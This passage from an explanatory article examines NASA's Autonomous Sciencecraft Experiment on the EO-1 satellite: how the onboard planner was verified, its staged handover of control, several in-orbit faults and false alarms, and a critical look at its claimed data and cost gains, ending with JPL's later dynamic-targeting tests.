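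Model checking found no errors. A first search covered 10 million states in 11.6 minutes on one processor. A second covered 2.5 billion in 2.6 days, or in eight hours on eight processors. The searches covered many more situations than the ASE team could have simulated. However, ASE was already running EO-1 by then, so the result played no part in the decision to fly ASE.

The search was also incomplete. To save memory, Spin recorded only a few bits for each state it had visited. Two different states can produce the same bits, and Spin then skips the second as if it had already checked it. Havelund and colleagues say the method can verify the absence of unsafe plans "with high probability", but they do not estimate what share of the EO-1 model's states they searched.

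The number of possible states can grow quickly with the number of activities. If 20 activities can run in any order, and each is either waiting, running or finished, there are 3<sup>20</sup> possible states, or about 3.5 billion. The larger search covered 2.5 billion. EO-1's constraints ruled out many combinations, and the tool could ignore parts of the model that did not affect the recorder, so the real total could have been much smaller than the number of activities suggests. Without that total, finding no violation in the states searched is encouraging but is not a proof.

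The translation also dropped times, durations, priorities and fractional numbers. Spin could check the order in which activities began and ended, but not how long they took. This probably did little harm in the recorder's case. Removing the times allows activities to happen in more orders than they could on the satellite, so a rule that holds in all of those orders should also hold in the real ones.

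Havelund and colleagues' tool left out timing, which was a serious loss for checking limits measured in minutes. Spin could have checked that every command to turn Hyperion on was followed by a command to turn it off, but not that the second command came within 19 minutes. Havelund and colleagues do not discuss the 19-minute limit, but this follows from the lack of timing. Earlier researchers had checked planner models with UPPAAL, a model checker that handles time, but Havelund and colleagues did not use it for EO-1.

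## What happened in orbit

ASE had been running EO-1 for years when researchers searched the satellite's model with Spin. The team had handed over control in stages, testing one part of the software at a time.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2003 | Cloud detection runs on board |
| May 2003 | SCL sends its first commands through the flight software bridge |
| July 2003 | EO-1 carries out plans that CASPER made on the ground |
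| October 2003 | CASPER and SCL run together on board |
| January 2004 | ASE completes its first full autonomous observation |
| April 2004 | ASE first reacts to its own analysis of an image |
| 14 May 2004 | The experiment meets its full success criteria |
| November 2004 | ASE becomes the primary operations system |

For the July 2003 tests, the team ran ASE on a workstation, captured the commands it produced for a coming orbit and added them to that day's normal upload. Rabideau, Chien and colleagues report in *Mission Operations with Autonomy* that the satellite carried them out without trouble. This let the team try CASPER's plans in orbit before CASPER was on board.

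A full observation was harder to supervise because the sequence, from turning the satellite to clearing the recorder, took several hours, far longer than a ground contact. The team first watched only the part in which the satellite took the image. Later they let the whole sequence run unsupervised, or "in the blind", and finished these tests in January 2004.

ASE had taken about 800 images by January 2005 and more than 1,500 by that April. Its longest unbroken run by then had lasted three weeks. In *Operational Lessons Learned from the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment*, Sherwood, Chien and colleagues later reported more than 200 tests in which ASE analysed one image and triggered another.

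NASA shut EO-1 down on 30 March 2017, for reasons unrelated to ASE. The satellite had used most of its fuel by 2011 and could no longer hold its orbit, so it passed over its targets earlier and earlier in the morning, when the light was less useful. The magazine Tech Briefs described ASE as still flying in June 2016, and slides from NASA JPL list its onboard analysis as running from 2004 to 2017. ASE ran for about 13 years, roughly 12 of them as the primary system. It may have stopped a few months before the satellite, because NASA planned to start disabling EO-1's systems in November 2016.

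AI Magazine reported that EO-1 had taken more than 50,000 images with ASE after almost ten years. That is about 14 a day, close to the satellite's usual output, so ASE must have handled most of its imaging. The final total was presumably higher.

### Two faults in the shared computer

The first serious fault came in November 2003, when the solid-state recorder switched off near the end of a test image under ASE's control. EO-1 was out of contact at the time, so engineers had to use stored telemetry to work out what had happened.

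Chien and colleagues took two and a half weeks to work out why the recorder had lost power. The processor that ASE shared with the recorder had been fully loaded, which the testbed had not predicted. The full load held up memory scrubbing, a background task that works through the recorder's memory to correct errors. If scrubbing got no processor time for more than eight seconds, a fault response cut the recorder's power. The available documentation did not mention this response, and the team discovered it only by reading the code.

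Scrubbing has to cover the memory a certain number of times a day, so a pause of a few seconds does no harm. The team patched the flight software to log an error instead of cutting the power. However, the patched software would apparently also only log a much longer stall, which could matter. Setting a longer time limit instead might have kept some of the protection.

The second serious fault followed a new release of ASE in January 2005. CASPER crashed while the satellite was again out of contact and seemed to be idle. A fault response restarted the processor, and EO-1 returned to conventional control. Engineers could not reproduce the crash on the testbed, so they reviewed the code they had added in the new release. They found that a routine for summarising science data was writing its results to the wrong address, in memory that CASPER was using. CASPER crashed only later, when it encountered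 the damaged data.

ASE's command checks were unlikely to prevent either fault. No forbidden command switched off the recorder, and the summary routine caused damage without sending any command. Running ASE on the second processor protected only the main processor, and nothing stopped the image analysis code from overwriting the planner's memory.

The automatic restart of the processor in January 2005 was correct and returned the satellite to a form of control that operators knew well, but the automatic response in November 2003 had turned a harmless delay into the loss of the recorder.

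### Resuming with a fault unexplained

After each of these faults, the JPL and Goddard teams agreed on what they would investigate and how long they would wait before resuming flight tests. In November 2003 the limit was three weeks. If they had not found the cause by then, they would resume the tests even though the recorder might switch off again. They also planned a test in which EO-1 would photograph a ground station, so that engineers could watch live telemetry if the fault came back. They found the cause half a week before the deadline.

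In January 2005 the operators suggested waiting only two weeks, because they had become comfortable with ASE after about a year of successful operation and 800 images. But that record was weak evidence about this fault, because the faulty code was new. If the team had resumed without finding the fault, the routine could have kept overwriting CASPER's memory. A crash was also one of the better outcomes, since CASPER might instead have kept producing plans from damaged data. SCL and the flight software would still have checked the resulting commands.

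A time limit stops one obscure fault from halting an experiment indefinitely, and agreeing on it early makes it harder for either side to change its standards later. But the fault is no less likely to recur just because three weeks have passed. The rule was reasonable for EO-1 largely because its primary mission was over.

The operators' confidence continued to grow. Chien and colleagues found that by 2005 EO-1's operators were often more willing to test and use ASE aggressively than some of the technologists, who had become strongly averse to risk. Chien and colleagues attributed the good working relationship to long visits by JPL staff to Goddard, where each team learned how the other worked. At first the team followed every detail of what ASE did, then monitored it much like a conventional system, and later moved towards "lights out" operation with less human attention.

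### Two false alarms

Tran and colleagues describe four other anomalies, none of which put the satellite in danger. In two of them, ASE reacted to a failure that had not happened.

On 1 April 2004, ASE was to photograph Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, analyse the image and request more images if the result crossed a threshold. It took the image and copied part of it into memory. But a bug in the flight software's time code kept SCL from confirming that the copying had finished, so SCL recorded the copy as a failure.

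Two classifiers needed the copied data. The ice classifier was due to run immediately. CASPER had already committed to running it and could no longer cancel it, but SCL blocked it because its precondition had not been met. The cloud classifier was not due for another hour, so CASPER had time to remove it from the schedule.

The two layers worked as intended, and SCL stopped what CASPER was too slow to cancel. Tran and colleagues present this as the layers keeping ASE safe, but the copying had succeeded, and the checks prevented the analysis the team was trying to test.

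The other false alarm came on 26 February 2005, after an image of Peru. SCL sent a command to close ALI's cover, received no confirmation and sent the command again. The cover had closed the first time, but the processor was so busy that SCL had not yet handled the reading that showed this. SCL had higher priority than ASE's other programs but lower priority than all the flight software's tasks. The team was still looking for the cause of the extra load when Tran and colleagues wrote their account.

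Repeating the command was harmless, and would have been the right response if the cover had failed to close. For both false alarms, Tran and colleagues suggest checking more than one reading before concluding that something has failed. Hyperion's cover, for example, had one reading for whether it was open or closed and another for how far open it was. A second reading might well have helped in April, but it would probably have helped less in February, because SCL would have needed time on the same overloaded processor to handle it.

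### Two constraints that were wrong

On 15 July 2004, ASE was supposed to send its stored images to the ground through the satellite's fast X-band transmitter. SCL would not allow the transmitter to be switched on until its voltage and current readings were at the right level. But those readings were valid only once the transmitter was on, so the condition could not be met.

The mistake had not shown up before flight because the testbed had no transmitter and its simulated readings stayed at their "on" values. Operators saw the warnings during the contact and started the transmission by hand. The fix was to delete the constraint, since there was no valid reading to check beforehand.

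Another check may have kept ASE from erasing images that nobody had received that day. SCL was due to clear the recorder after the transmission, but the check stopped it because the transmission had not succeeded.

The anomaly of 31 January 2005 began when operators made an unscheduled contact with EO-1 and switched on its transmitter without going through CASPER. CASPER's next planned contact also began by switching the transmitter on, but its model did not allow a change from "on" to "on". CASPER treated this as a conflict and deleted the planned contact.

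The operators switched the transmitter off when they finished, which removed the conflict. But CASPER did not restore the contact, because of the risk of adding it too close to its start time. The team learned of the deletion only when EO-1 failed to begin the contact several hours later.

Losing a contact was more serious than losing an image, because people supervised ASE through contacts. The software had cancelled this one in response to the operators' own actions. They never lost control of the satellite, because they could still reach it by hand, as they had just done. The team removed the constraint on changes of transmitter state and judged that this posed no risk to the spacecraft. A more general solution would have been to make CASPER wait before repairing a conflict that might soon disappear. JPL had begun work on this but did not fly it on EO-1.

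### Fixes that removed checks

Three of the six fixes therefore removed or weakened a check. The case for doing so was strongest in July 2004, when a constraint in CASPER's model blocked every use of the transmitter. The constraint had done more harm than good, although without it CASPER had one less way to notice an unexpected change. The recorder's fault response is harder to judge because it was not in the documentation, so the team had little explanation of why the original engineers had wanted it.

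Sherwood and colleagues report that SCL originally had a much larger set of safety constraints. Checking them on EO-1's slow processor, with telemetry arriving late, delayed urgent commands. Instruments turned on late and stayed on too long, so the satellite recorded more data than planned. The team had to cut some of the checks and simplify both the code and the model.

Adding a check can therefore make a slow system less safe in another way. The overruns lasted only seconds, far too short a time to overheat Hyperion, but they show that the team could not add safeguards without limit. Sherwood and colleagues do not list the constraints they removed, so it is hard to tell how much protection the satellite lost.

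### A hundredfold gain in data

The project's most striking claim is that ASE increased the science return per megabyte sent to the ground by a factor of 100. The goal had been a factor of ten. Sherwood and colleagues give these figures:

| Subject | Data acquired | Data returned | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volcanoes | 33,750 MB | 294 MB | 115 times |
| Ice | 38,100 MB | 304 MB | 125 times |
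| Floods | 25,500 MB | 239 MB | 106 times |
| Total | 97,350 MB | 837 MB | 116 times |

ASE reduced the amount of data it sent by transmitting summaries instead of whole images. For a volcano, it could send the heat signature, and for a flood, a map of the water. The table shows the reduction in data, which amounts to a hundredfold gain in science only if a summary is as useful as the full image. A summary may be enough for someone who only wants to know whether a lake has frozen, but a scientist who wants to check the classifier's result, or study something it wasn't designed to detect, needs the full image.

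Sherwood and colleagues also estimated the gain in dollars. They valued EO-1's normal output at $2.4 million a year, based on eight paid images a day at $1,000 each. They then assumed that ASE made the science ten times as valuable, which added $21.6 million a year, or $108 million over five years. The $108 million is not a reliable estimate, because there is no evidence that customers who had paid $1,000 for an image would have paid the same for a summary, or bought ten times as many images.

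### Lower costs and faster responses

The savings in operating costs are much more believable. EO-1's mission manager calculated that the labour cost of ground operations fell from $2.5 million to $1.0 million a year. Chien and colleagues say the reduction was instrumental in extending the mission from 2005 to 2007. However, the $1.5 million includes savings from automating the ground system at the same time, so the onboard software accounts for only part of it.

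The satellite's output is also weak evidence for ASE. The original plan was for EO-1 to take several images a day, and by 2005 it was taking about 16. Chien and colleagues credit the operations team with much of this improvement and say that most of the easy gains from automation had come before ASE flew. Their paper also gives 120 scenes a day, which cannot be right if the satellite took 16 images a day. The intended figure may have been 120 a week, since 16 a day comes to 112 a week.

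ASE's clearest benefit was that it could change plans quickly. Before ASE, scientists often waited several days for ground stations to deliver image data on tape, then had to take new requests to a weekly planning meeting or negotiate a change by hand. Rabideau and colleagues explain that once the commands were on the satellite, a change was usually not worth the risk. With ASE, scientists routinely made requests two days ahead, and the satellite could respond to its own images within hours, as it did at Mount Erebus. Other satellites and ground sensors could also trigger observations automatically, and had triggered hundreds by 2006.

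All these figures come from people who built ASE or operated EO-1, and who had an interest in showing that the experiment was worthwhile. The figures are probably reliable for things the team could count directly, such as megabytes and staff costs. The estimates of scientific value depend much more on the team's assumptions.

### From an hour to 90 seconds

ASE needed about an hour to analyse an image and respond. In that time EO-1 travelled more than halfway round the Earth, so it could only take a second image on a later pass. A JPL team also led by Steve Chien has since tested Dynamic Targeting, which responds before the satellite has passed the target.

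The first flight test took place in July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a commercial satellite the size of a briefcase. The satellite tilted forward by 40 to 50 degrees and photographed the ground about 500 kilometres ahead. While onboard software searched the image for cloud and chose where to point the camera for a clear view, the satellite tilted back to look almost straight down for a second image. According to NASA JPL's *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), the process took less than 90 seconds and involved no people. The team had run eight tests by the end of August, and slides from NASA JPL (2025) date the demonstration to July–September.

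That is at least 40 times faster than ASE, but the tasks were different. CASPER had to fit a new observation into a crowded schedule, while Dynamic Targeting only had to choose a direction for an image it was about to take. The image analysis is easier to compare. ASE took 57 minutes to copy and analyse the Erebus image. CogniSAT-6 had six seconds to analyse the clouds and choose a direction, and it saved time by reading just three of its 32 colour bands. In these first tests, the satellite avoided clouds. JPL left for later flights the search for fires and eruptions, which would be closer to ASE's work at Erebus.

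JPL's next project, Federated Autonomous MEasurement (FAME), is meant to let many satellites pass observation requests to one another. *FAME*, a project description from NASA's Earth Science Technology Office, describes a planned network of dozens of spacecraft from companies and space agencies. The space writer Boucher gives JPL's targets as seven spacecraft by spring 2026, 20 by late 2027 and perhaps 60 by mid-2028. Open Cosmos (2026), which built CogniSAT-6, announced in April 2026 that two of its satellites would join. Loft Orbital's *Loft Selected by NASA JPL to Deploy AI Software* gives June 2026 as the planned start of further flight demonstrations. These are still plans, so the 2025 flights remain the better comparison with ASE's speed.
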